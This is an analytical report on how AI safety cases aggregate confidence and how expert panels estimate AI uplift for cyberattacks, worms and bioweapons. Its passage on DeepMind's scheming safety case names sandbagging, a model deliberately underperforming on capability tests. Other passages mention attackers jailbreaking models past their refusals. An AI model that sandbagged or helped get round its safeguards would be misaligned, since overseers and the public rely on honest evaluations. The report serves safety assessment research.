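| Leaf claim | Probability given the evidence | Side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new type of attack within a day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
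| Staff revise the safety case within five days of detection | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The model goes offline within a day of the safety claim becoming false | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

The side-claims in the table concern the quality of the evidence, such as whether a test of the emergency protocol was realistic. A fourth side-claim, also at 0.8, is that the three steps follow one another without delay. Multiplying all seven confidences gives 0.17. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts bound is zero. This means that these figures don't guarantee any minimum confidence above zero that the shutdown will work, not that it is sure to fail.

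The three leaf probabilities alone would have given 0.43 by the product rule and 0.3 by sum of doubts. The side-claims account for the rest of the fall. This gives developers an incentive to leave side-claims out, since doing so raises the score even though it makes the safety case worse. Barrett and colleagues recognise that a more thorough case tends to score lower because it has more claims. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors adjust the result of a step to reflect how well justified it is, but this adds another subjective number.

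For this fragment to reach 95% confidence, the doubts about its seven components can total at most five percentage points. If each component has an equal share, about 0.7 points, each needs a probability of about 99.3%. The product rule gives nearly the same answer, since the seventh root of 0.95 is 0.9927. A full safety case is much larger, and with 50 components, each would need a probability of about 99.9%.

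Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example in which every claim rests on three sub-claims and a side-claim, and everything at the bottom has a probability of 99%. By the product rule, confidence falls to 96% one level up, 85% at the second level, 52% at the third and 7% at the fourth. Under both rules, the result depends only on the numbers at the bottom, so the shape of the argument doesn't affect it.

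It would also be hard to show that a panel's 99.3% confidence was justified. A calibrated panel would be wrong on about one such claim in 140. Suppose someone tests a panel on 100 claims with known answers, the same number of questions Barrett and colleagues used. A panel that was right only 98% of the time would still have a 40% chance of making at most one error, so the test could not reliably distinguish it from a panel that was right 99.3% of the time. The difference matters because seven independent components at 98% give only 87% confidence overall.

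### Five points either way

If each of seven components has a confidence of 0.95, the product rule gives an overall confidence of 0.70 and the sum-of-doubts bound is 0.65. At 0.90 each, these fall to 0.48 and 0.30. If the approval threshold lies between the results for 0.95 and 0.90, an error of five points in the elicited probabilities determines whether the model is deployed. That is not a large error for a panel, since the simulated panel's estimates for the defeaters varied by about that much between identical runs.

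The error in the sum of doubts depends on whether the errors in the seven estimates are related. Suppose each estimate is typically five points off, some too high and some too low, and the errors are independent. They partly cancel, and the sum is typically off by about 13 points (5 times the square root of 7). If all seven estimates are five points too high, the sum is 35 points too high.

When one panel estimates every claim, its errors are likely to run in the same direction. If one language model plays all the experts, any general tendency it has will affect all seven answers. For example, a tendency to answer yes would make the safety case look stronger when the panel rates safety claims. Human experts share errors too. Those who think too well of company procedures will overrate the monitoring, the revision and the shutdown. Adding more panellists of the same kind reduces the random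 error in each estimate but not the shared error.

The sum-of-doubts bound does not protect against shared errors in the estimates, because it allows for any relation between the claims but assumes that every probability is correct. In the shutdown example, reliance on the same team could make the failures coincide, so that true confidence is higher than the product of the probabilities. But overestimating that team would make every estimate too high, which would inflate the calculated confidence. An assessor should at least repeat the calculation with every elicited probability lowered by five or ten percentage points and report both results.

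### Asking less of the panel

The most obvious remedy is to support a claim with two independent lines of argument. Both then have to fail before the claim loses its support, so the doubts multiply. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. The doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. This could greatly reduce the confidence the panel needs to have in each line. Two independent lines at about 91.5% each would bring one component of the shutdown argument to 99.3%.

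This gain in confidence depends on how independent the two lines of evidence are. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the result by confidence in a side-claim that the lines are diverse and independent enough. With 90% for the side-claim, the combined figure falls to 89.5%, lower than testing alone gave. That seems too harsh, since adding static analysis can't make the tests worse. For lines that may overlap completely, they also have a more cautious rule, which takes the confidence of the stronger line, here 95%. Neither figure is close to 99.3%.

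Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how hard it is to make lines of argument independent. It argues that to cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both the stealth of a top human and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own circumstances, so the argument holds if Gemini lacks either. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) objects that DeepMind hasn't proved that Gemini isn't sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. A sandbagging model could fail the tests for both abilities, so this one doubt threatens both lines of argument.

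For other arguments, Bloomfield and Rushby use a weighted average. If a safety case treats separate situations one by one, they weight the confidence for each situation by its share of the risk and add the results. If the confidence for every situation is off by five points in the same direction, the total is also off by five points. The rule fits when only one of the situations will arise, but a released model faces amateur and skilled criminals at the same time, and the safety claim must hold for both. An average can also hide a weak claim. In Graydon and Holloway's example, two equally weighted sub-claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. Splitting the stronger one into ten claims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived, because confidence in the smaller claims would normally be lower.

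When a number is needed, they prefer to put the probability inside the claim and argue for it there. The shutdown example would benefit from this. It currently counts a two-day detection as a failure, even if staff revise the safety case in three days and switch the model off on the sixth day. The developer could instead run drills, record the total time, and claim that it would meet the seven-day limit in at least 90% of cases. Measurements would replace several of the panel's guesses, and a fast step could make up for a slow one. The panel would still have to judge whether the drills resemble a real attack with money at stake.

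This approach is more developed for aircraft software. If a system has run for some time without failure and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run as long again without failing is only about 50%. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that with 95% prior confidence that the software has no critical faults, the same record makes it likely to run ten times as long without failing. The argument still starts from a judgment, but most of the rest is statistics. It would carry over poorly to cyber misuse, because attackers change their methods and a month without incidents is weak evidence about the next.

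A weaker top claim, one that allows a stated probability of harm, helps less. An honest panel can give higher probabilities, but errors accumulate as before, and the decision-maker has to accept whatever risk the claim allows. The risk if the argument is wrong also matters. The 2007 bound for reactor software assumed certain failure in that case, but Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula that allows a lower figure:

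overall risk = *c* × *r* + (1 − *c*) × *r*′,

where *c* is the confidence in the argument, *r* the risk if it is right and *r*′ the risk if it is wrong. Suppose a developer is 70% confident that the chance of billion-dollar damage is 1%. If the chance would be 5% were the argument wrong, the overall figure is 2.2%. If it would be 20%, the overall figure is 6.7%. Someone has to estimate *r*′, which may be harder than anything in the original safety case.

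Bayesian networks, which some cyber risk models also use, require experts to make more estimates. A network shows which variables influence which, and a table for each variable gives its probability under every combination of influences. This works well for representing a shared cause, such as a budget cut that would slow both monitoring and shutdown. But for a yes-or-no claim with three yes-or-no influences, experts have to imagine eight combinations and estimate a probability for each, instead of estimating just one. In a software-testing example by Bloomfield and Rushby, requiring a specification that is easy to test lowers the chance of accepting a faulty system from 33% to 13%. They say the inputs were "plucked from the air" and recommend such models mainly for exploring how the parts of an argument affect one another.

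### What the inventors think of the numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby have never relied much on the absolute figures. They warned in their 2022 report that these "must be used with caution", because different assessors may give very different probabilities for the same evidence and the generic rules probably understate confidence. They recommended using the figures to find the weak parts of an argument and to decide where less evidence is enough for a less critical system. Barrett and colleagues agreed after trying the method. Such comparisons can still be useful if a panel is somewhat too optimistic, as long as its bias is similar for the arguments being compared.

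By December 2025 the inventors, Bloomfield and Rushby, had written of the product and sum-of-doubts rules that "we no longer recommend them for general use", because the rules always give very low confidence in the top claim and take little account of the argument. They now choose a rule for each step according to how its sub-claims are related. When they reworked the shutdown example, the product rule was still the right one, because each step is conditional on the one before. They got 21.8%, slightly above the earlier 17% only because they left out the side-claim about delays. The calculation is exact if the experts estimate each step assuming the earlier ones succeeded, so the question put to them should state that assumption.

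The 2026 review of DeepMind's scheming case concerned a real model, Gemini, but published no confidence figure. Six reviewers, including Barrett and Bloomfield, spent about four person-months on it. They considered the necessary probabilities highly subjective and the pieces of evidence too interdependent. They also didn't assess confidence in the top claim, because the argument had unresolved defeaters. Instead, they graded the evidence in words. DeepMind's tests gave "moderate confirmation" that Gemini didn't reliably show the dangerous abilities on the tasks set, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacked them in deployment. The main disputes were over whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to real use.

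## The first human panels on AI help for cyberattacks

About a year before the review of DeepMind's scheming case, SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, asked a panel of cybersecurity experts to estimate numerically what a model's test results mean for real use. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) showed the experts what a model could do on Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag exercises, and asked how much such a model would help a crime group (*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*).

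The Cybench pilot covers one step of an attack on a large American company. In the full scenario, criminals get in with deceptive emails, install malware, move through the company's systems, and then steal data or money, or demand a ransom. The risk model has six factors: the number of crime groups, the attempts each makes in a year, the chances of success at three successive steps, and the damage from a successful attack. Their product is the expected damage per year, so doubling one factor alone doubles the total.

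Murray and colleagues chose the step in which the group creates and deploys working malware, because it depends on coding skill, which several benchmarks measure. They told the panel to assume the emails had worked and the group could use the model freely, either by getting around its safeguards or by having its own copy. The answers therefore don't account for how hard it would be to get that access.

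They also gave the panel a baseline, a 25% chance that the group succeeds without a language model. This estimate came from professional forecasters in another study, *Estimating the marginal risk of LLMs*, which was unpublished at the time.

### Five tasks in two hours

Each Cybench task has a first solve time, the time the fastest human team took to solve it in competition. Murray and colleagues picked five tasks related to writing malware, with first solve times of 7, 42, 123, 244 and 330 minutes. For each one, the panellists had to assume it was the hardest task the model could solve and estimate the group's chance of success.

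The two-hour online workshop followed the IDEA protocol. The panellists split into two groups, with colleagues from the same organisation kept apart, and spent 15 minutes on each task. They had seven and a half minutes to read a description of the task and write a first estimate with a short reason. They then spent five minutes looking at the others' estimates and discussing them, and two and a half minutes giving a final estimate. Each panellist gave a single percentage, without the usual lowest and highest values, so the study measured how much the panellists disagreed but not how unsure each of them was.

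SaferAI invited 20 experts and 11 accepted. Two couldn't attend and two more left after the first hour, so seven finished. Murray and colleagues then excluded two experts' responses because conversations after the workshop confirmed that they had misread the question. The published table lists seven panellists, but two of them have no answers after the second task. It isn't clear whether those two left early or misread the question. Either way, the results for the three harder tasks come from five people.

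Nine participants agreed to have their names published. Two worked at the UK AI Security Institute and one at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, though none of the participants represented their employers. Another, Pierre-François Gimenez, was one of the study's five authors.

The table gives every final answer, along with a simple average for each task.

| First solve time of the hardest task solved | Group A | Group B | Average |
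|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28%, 29%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 30%, 25.5% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 45%, 41%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28%, 28% | 36% |
| 123 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% | 35% |
| 244 minutes | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% | 48% |
| 330 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues fitted a curve to these estimates from the pilot. They estimated that the models of the time would raise the group's chance of success by five to ten percentage points, to 30–35%. In tests by the British and American AI institutes, those models had reliably solved most tasks with first solve times of up to 32 minutes, which puts them between the first two rows. Murray and colleagues estimated that a model that solves the whole benchmark would raise the chance to 40–65%.

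The second range describes the uncertainty around an average that didn't match any panellist's view. On the hardest task, three of the five panellists gave final answers of at least 70% and the other two gave 38%, so no answer was between 40% and 65%. The range also goes a little beyond what the panel considered, because four Cybench tasks have longer first solve times than the hardest one shown, including one that took about 24 hours.

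In the risk model, if nothing else changes, Group A's average of 72% nearly triples the expected damage from this kind of attack, while Group B's 38% raises it by about half. A regulator willing to tolerate a doubling would therefore approve the AI model based on Group B's figure but block it based on Group A's.

### Puzzles and real attacks

The two groups had seen the same task descriptions. Group A reasoned that many crime groups have limited technical skill, so a model that can solve complex problems would help them a lot. Its members also thought the harder tasks came close to the difficulties of real malware development.

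Group B thought that a model able to solve capture-the-flag tasks would add little to a real operation, because the tasks are isolated puzzles while a real operation is messy and involves many connected problems. The group also thought that few criminals would know how to use a language model well.

This disagreement is about the side-claim in the template by Goemans and colleagues that the exercises resemble real attacks. Group B's view helps a developer whose model scores badly if real attacks are harder than the puzzles, because a model that fails the puzzles then shouldn't be much of a threat. If real attacks are merely different from the puzzles, a low score is no better evidence of how the model would perform in them than a high score.

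Murray and colleagues call the distance between a test result and its real-world meaning the "inference gap". They suggest that the greatest uncertainty about AI risk may come from not knowing which measurements matter, and they don't think building more capture-the-flag exercises would help. They prefer uplift studies, in which people attempt a realistic task with and without a model, and combinations of tests with different weaknesses.

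Some of the disagreement came from the wording of the question. Panellists asked how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or only once. Murray and colleagues noticed that panellists were answering with different assumptions. Panellists also doubted that first solve time was a good measure of difficulty, because a task can take a long time just because it is tedious. For roughly this reason, one panellist gave a final answer of 45% for the second task and 40% for the third, although the third had taken the fastest human team nearly three times as long.

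Other weaknesses probably pushed the estimates up. The tasks came in order of difficulty, and some panellists felt inclined to raise their figure each time. Several high estimates also came from people working outside their specialty. One panellist gave 60% for the fourth task but admitted to not understanding every stage of it. Another gave 70% for the fifth but warned that a weakness in the task's programming language might have made the task look harder than it was.

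The 25% baseline may also have lowered the panel's estimates of how much the model would help. One panellist reasoned that an attacker who already succeeds a quarter of the time must have most of the skills that the easiest task tests, so the model would add little. A panel with a baseline of 5% might have imagined a less capable attacker and estimated that the model would help more.

### What the discussions changed

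The raw estimates show the effect of discussion. On the easiest task, before any discussion, one member of Group B put the chance of success at 75%, while the other two gave 25% and 25.5%. Five minutes later, the first member had lowered the estimate to 30%. The table doesn't include a reason for the original figure, but a jump from 25% to 75% because a model can solve a seven-minute puzzle looks more like a misreading than a considered view. If so, the discussion served one of its purposes by correcting the mistake.

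Elsewhere it's harder to tell whether people were learning from one another or conforming. Panellists made seven changes of at least five percentage points, six of them towards the average of the rest of their group. In Group A, for example, one panellist moved from 40% to 55% on the fourth task, where the other two had started at 55% and 60%. The two people left in Group B gave identical final answers on all three of the harder tasks.

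The influence also lasted from one task to the next. Before the final discussion, a member of Group B wrote that the earlier conversations had shifted the question from how hard a task was to whether it resembled a real network. Only the first estimates for the easiest task were therefore independent, as all first-round answers in a Delphi study should be. Apart from the 75%, those estimates all fell between 25% and 35%.

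Murray and colleagues say the two groups separately converged on different lines of reasoning, which suggests that a panellist might have given a very different estimate in the other group. But chance could also have put the panellists inclined to give high estimates together. Even if the groups had no effect on the answers of the five who finished, randomly splitting them into groups of three and two would put all three high estimates in the group of three one time in ten. A larger study could test whether the groups affected the estimates by running more groups or by mixing the members again halfway through.

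Murray and colleagues suggest treating Group B's estimates as a conservative lower bound on the uplift. That seems to give too much weight to estimates from two people who had been talking to each other for over an hour. If Group B was right that puzzles are weak evidence about real operations, the true uplift could be close to zero.

The pilot was still a useful first attempt, and the paper presents it as one. It found a specific reason why experts disagree, which a simple survey might have missed. SaferAI later ran a much larger study with nine cyber risk models, and Lorenz and Fritz repeated the pilot with language models as the panellists.

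### After models solved the benchmark

When the pilot appeared in March 2025, a model that could solve all of Cybench was hypothetical. GPT-4o had led the benchmark in 2024 with 12.5%, according to AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026). In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 100% of the tasks with 30 attempts at each. Two months later Claude Mythos Preview solved 35 of the 40 tasks, each on the first attempt. *Section 3*, a summary of the model's system card, explains that Anthropic's test set-up couldn't run the other five.

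The condition behind the 40–65% estimate has therefore been met, for practical purposes, since spring 2026. If the estimate is right, a crime group with unrestricted use of such a model would be roughly twice as likely to produce working malware as one without it. Unrestricted use is a large assumption, because Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders.

A bigger problem is that the pilot's scale stops at the benchmark's hardest task. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview have nearly the same Cybench score, so the pilot's curve would assign them nearly the same risk. Anthropic also had both models try to write working attack code for the same flaws in the Firefox browser. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. The panel's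 question assumed that the given task was the hardest the model could solve, but Mythos Preview can do much harder things. The 40–65% estimate is out of date for a model like that, and at least Group A would presumably have given a higher one.

*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that Anthropic wrote of Opus 4.6 that it could no longer use current cyber benchmarks to track progress. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Anyone repeating the pilot would have to start again with tests like these, which may not stay useful for long either.

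New evidence also bears on Group B's objection. The UK AI Security Institute runs simulated cyberattacks, which are closer to a whole operation than a single puzzle is. In 2026, a version of Claude Mythos became the first model to complete all of them (The Decoder, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*). This weakens the argument that models can only solve isolated problems. It doesn't show that an ordinary crime group could get the same performance from a model, or that a company's defenders would fail to notice the attack.

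Much the same dispute has continued outside the panel. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but it was unclear how much the ability to find them had improved in practice. Sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. A panel today would have better tests to look at than the pilot's did, but I expect its members would disagree about the same question.

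### A survey about computer worms

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which helped write the cyber safety case template, tried to avoid the inference gap by not including benchmark scores in its question. Halstead and Righetti asked how much damage would follow if AI gave attackers one specific ability. Testers can then check separately whether a given model provides that ability.

Their subject was computer worms, programs that spread from one machine to another without the attacker having to break into each, and especially those that wipe, corrupt or encrypt data. The two best-known examples, WannaCry and NotPetya, struck in 2017. Halstead and Righetti put the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. Both used attack code that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Halstead and Righetti call code of this quality an "elite exploit", meaning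 that it needs no action by the victim, gives the attacker a high degree of control and works against software on more than 10 million machines. They argue that writing such code is much harder than everything else involved in building a worm, and that this is what holds most attackers back.

In the scenario, a study at the end of 2025 had found that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers write elite exploits within three months of full-time work. By default, respondents had to assume that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards. For comparison, they also estimated the risk if AI made no further progress.

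GovAI ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute and invited 33 people. In the first wave, in July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts responded, although two experts answered only a shorter version. The second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026, drew 13 superforecasters but only four experts. The organisers chose experts they could easily reach. They paid respondents about $700 each on average and gave them a 16-page briefing that left out the authors' own estimates.

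The respondents didn't discuss their answers or revise them after seeing anyone else's, so this was a survey and not a Delphi study. Their answers were therefore independent, unlike most of the pilot's, but nobody could question an estimate like the pilot's 75%. The organisers tried to prevent misreadings by testing and rewriting the questions twice beforehand.

The worm study may have grown out of the project that supplied the pilot's 25% baseline, but the evidence is circumstantial. Three of that project's seven authors, Noemi Dreksler, Markus Anderljung and Ben Garfinkel, are at GovAI and commented on the worm report. The study may be more closely related to GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which starts from the same question of what test results imply for overall risk.

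The pool of experts is also small. Three of the nine named participants in the Cybench pilot (Asher Brass, Omer Nevo and Jessica Wang) reviewed, discussed or commented on the worm report, and some of the worm survey's experts gave feedback on the report's drafts. Agreement between the two studies would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between studies whose experts had no such connections.

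### Who would release a worm

The risk model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class *i*, the chance of an attack in a year is

*p*ᵢ = capability × willingness,

where capability is the chance that the class can build such a worm, and willingness is the chance that at least one member would release it if able. The expected damage from the first major worm of the year is then

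[1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₅)] × damage per attack.

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks. Halstead and Righetti stopped at the first attack because it might lead to better defences or to imitators, and they couldn't model either. They estimated the damage themselves and asked the respondents to judge capability and willingness.

The table shows what the second-wave medians imply for a year without further AI progress. I multiplied the medians, which is cruder than the simulation Halstead and Righetti ran with full ranges of uncertainty.

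| Attackers | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams of about ten experienced hackers | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 11% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 1% | 8% | 12% |
| The most capable states | 3% | 32% | 5% |
| Any attacker | 4% | 38% | 26% |

Since 2009, two such worms have each done at least $1 billion of damage, a rate of about 13% a year. Halstead and Righetti say that the three sets of estimates broadly agree on the order of magnitude of the risk, but this is only loosely true, since the highest total is nine times the lowest. The experts also attributed most of the risk to the leading states, while the superforecasters attributed most of it to weaker states and criminal teams. Individual experts disagreed too. Some gave the second tier of states a 1–5% chance of being able to write an elite exploit, and several others gave more than 50%.

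Another weakness of the model is that it treats all attackers in a class as equally capable, so a capability of 25% means a one-in-four chance that the whole class can do the job. This matters for professional hackers working alone, the most important class in the AI scenario. Respondents thought there were between 10,000 and 100,000 of them, so if a quarter could write elite exploits, that would be thousands of people. Halstead and Righetti write that, in retrospect, it might have been better to model the number of attackers separately.

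### How far the expected damage rose

In the risk model, AI help raised expected damage from the first major worm by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Participants in the first wave also estimated the risk directly, without the model. The median expert's probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 rose by a factor of 3.5, to 41%, and the median superforecaster's tripled, to 15%.

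Respondents also estimated the total damage from all such worms in 2026. The experts' median rose from about $15 billion to $67 billion, and the superforecasters' from $10 billion to $33 billion. The headline claim that expected damage would rise two- to fivefold is based on these figures.

Halstead and Righetti don't believe the starting points, because past worms imply damage of about $1 billion a year, a tenth or less of what the respondents expected even without further AI progress. The way the survey calculated the totals may explain part of the gap. Respondents gave a probability for each range of damage, and the organisers multiplied each probability by the damage and added the results. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. Using the middle of that range, this alone adds $5.5 billion, more than half of the $10 billion total. Few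 people can tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand, but here the difference changes the total by about $5 billion a year. Respondents could correct the calculated totals, so in some sense they accepted them.

The ratio may be more reliable than the dollar amounts, because people who overrate disasters would give inflated estimates for both scenarios. The estimated risk of a $10 billion worm rose by a similar factor, which gives the ratio some support, though the same people answered both questions. Neither scenario's forecasts can be scored, because one scenario assumes, contrary to fact, that AI stopped improving in 2025, and the other depends on the result of a hypothetical study.

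### Disagreement over how to release a model

The survey then asked whether two policies would reduce the risk compared with letting anyone download the model. Under the first, the developer keeps the model on its own servers, trains it to refuse requests for attack code and tries to block ways round the refusals. Under the second, four large software companies and three vetted groups of security researchers get an unrestricted version four months before everyone else.

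The median expert and the median superforecaster thought both policies would help, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Many thought refusals would stop amateurs more than skilled attackers, who could get around them or steal the model. Some doubted that four months would be enough to find and fix so many flaws, or thought that the eventual open release would undo most of the benefit.

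This disagreement probably comes largely from different views of who the attackers are. If the danger comes mainly from lone hackers, refusals could remove much of it, but they would do little about a leading state, which can probably write elite exploits already. Only four to eight experts answered each question, too few to test whether those who feared states also doubted the safeguards.

Respondents also said when they expected AI to provide this ability. The median years were 2031 for the experts and 2029 for the superforecasters in the report's summary, but 2032 and 2030 in its main text. A few months after the second wave closed, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described it as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Halstead and Righetti don't think the threshold has been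 met, because no version without strong safeguards had been publicly released when they wrote. But they find it hard to rule out that such a version would meet it, and they say both groups' forecasts now look conservative.

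## Expert forecasts of biological risk and how uplift forecasts have fared

Forecasts of biological risk have involved more people than the small panels on cyberattacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

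The generalists had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The experts came from leading molecular biology labs, a professional consortium, think tanks, and workshops on AI and biosecurity. Most had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. People who attend such workshops may worry about the subject more than other biologists do.

### An epidemic in 2028

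Respondents estimated the risk unconditionally, and then under 13 assumptions about what language models could do. One assumption was that in early 2026 a model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments. In other questions, respondents assumed that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to produce a known virus, and estimated how much safeguards would lower the risk.

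| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| A model matches the top virology team on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to produce a known virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The generalists gave similar answers to the capability questions. Such an epidemic would happen about once every 330 years at an annual risk of 0.3%, and about once every 67 years at 1.5%.

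The second and third rows are in an odd order. The median expert gave a slightly lower risk to a world in which half of all non-experts can produce a virus than to one in which a model does well on a written test, although the first sounds more dangerous. With 46 respondents, this could easily be chance. Or experts may have taken the test result as a sign of broad ability with many viruses, while the other question concerned only one. Either way, a difference of a quarter of a percentage point between two of these medians doesn't mean much.

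In the last row, developers keep their models on their own servers and protect them against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's refusals, and major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The experts estimated that these safeguards together would undo about nine-tenths of the increase. But a developer controls only the safeguards on its own models, so it can't claim the whole reduction in its safety case unless governments have required screening.

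The institute's summary gives confidence intervals for the medians. These show how precisely the survey estimated the medians, and they can be narrow even if individual experts disagree widely. A later survey suggests that experts do disagree widely. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues put a similar question to 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the respondents gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

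For GovAI's report on bioterrorism, six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the author's estimate of deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers. Their medians were similar to the author's, though every forecast was highly uncertain. The report they reviewed contained the author's figures, so some of this agreement may be due to anchoring.

### A threshold crossed five years early

Most respondents in the 2025 study thought no model would match the top virologists on the test until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then measured how well teams of virologists did, and found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the best of these teams in April 2025. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) found that o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists on the test's text-only questions. The best score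 on those questions had more than quadrupled in about two and a half years, so forecasters had a trend to follow.

It would be easy to conclude that people who were wrong by five years about the test must also be wrong about the epidemic. But these were separate forecasts. If C is the event that a model matches the virologists by early 2026, then

P(epidemic) = P(epidemic, given C) × P(C) + P(epidemic, given no C) × (1 − P(C)).

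The experts underestimated the probability of C. Their 1.5% figure estimates the probability of an epidemic if C occurs, and it could still be right.

The missed date is more of a problem for the unconditional 0.3%. If the overall risk is 0.3% and the risk given C is 1.5%, P(C) can't be more than 20%, even if there is no risk without C. If the risk without C is 0.25%, P(C) is only 4%. Median answers to different questions don't have to be exactly consistent, but the baseline was evidently low partly because the experts thought C unlikely. An expert who held these views and then learned that C had happened should have moved from 0.3% to 1.5%, provided nothing else had changed.

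Experts may well also have concluded, reasonably, that the test was weaker evidence of practical ability than it had seemed. An expert who expected C in the 2030s might have imagined that any model capable of it by 2026 would be astonishing in other ways too, and made the 1.5% forecast for that imagined world. But when o3 passed, it was a fairly ordinary new model in most other respects.

The survey by Parry and colleagues fits this reading. They ran it no earlier than August 2025, months after o3's result, and the median was still 0.3%. Their question was slightly broader, because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. But the respondents were different people, and some may not have heard about the test. At the least, a model having met the condition isn't enough reason to quote the 1.5% as the experts' current estimate.

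The missed date counts a little against the experts' judgment, because someone who misjudges what models can do is also less likely to know what a test score implies. This is a reason to trust the 1.5% less, but it doesn't show whether the figure is too high or too low.

### Novices in a laboratory

An experiment can measure whether a model that does well on such tests can help a beginner in the laboratory. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran one from June to August 2025. In it, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble building a virus (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants or were short.

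Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 participants to a group that could use the internet but no language models, and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Both groups got a fully equipped lab and a list of goals, but no instructions. Assessors who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results. The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks.

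Parry and colleagues collected forecasts before anyone knew the outcome. The ratios in the table are the second percentage divided by the first.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Assumed in planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
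| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecasters expected far too many novices with language models to succeed. Only four of the 77 did. If the true success rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been less than one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would have been about 1 in 280. The median forecast for the internet group was also high, but might not have been far wrong, since a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes among 76 people about one time in eleven.

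The trial is much weaker evidence about the ratio, which a risk model would use to scale up its baseline. Because there were only nine successes in total, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is wide, running from 0.24 to 2.62, and it includes the forecasters' 2.3. Hong and colleagues calculate that, given how few people succeeded without a language model, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

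There were signs that the models helped. More people in the language-model group grew and maintained cells (69% against 55%), and the group got further on nearly every intermediate step. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an analysis they devised after seeing the data, and estimated that using a model multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4 (range 0.74 to 2.62).

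Parry and colleagues found that the virologists forecast the trial worst and the superforecasters best. This is true of the percentages, though the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant. The virologists' ratio of 1.3, however, is the closest in the table to the pooled estimate. The virologists greatly overrated what beginners can do in a lab and had fairly modest expectations of the models. A ratio of two medians is a crude summary of a group's views, and the trial can't rule out the other ratios. Still, it matters which quantity a panel has to estimate. The full group's forecast for novices with a model was about five times the observed rate, but its implied multiplier was only about 1.6 times the pooled estimate. A risk model that has a good baseline from another source would need only the multiplier from the panel.

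Participants' own impressions were also unreliable. Over the eight weeks, those with language models came to think the models were less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

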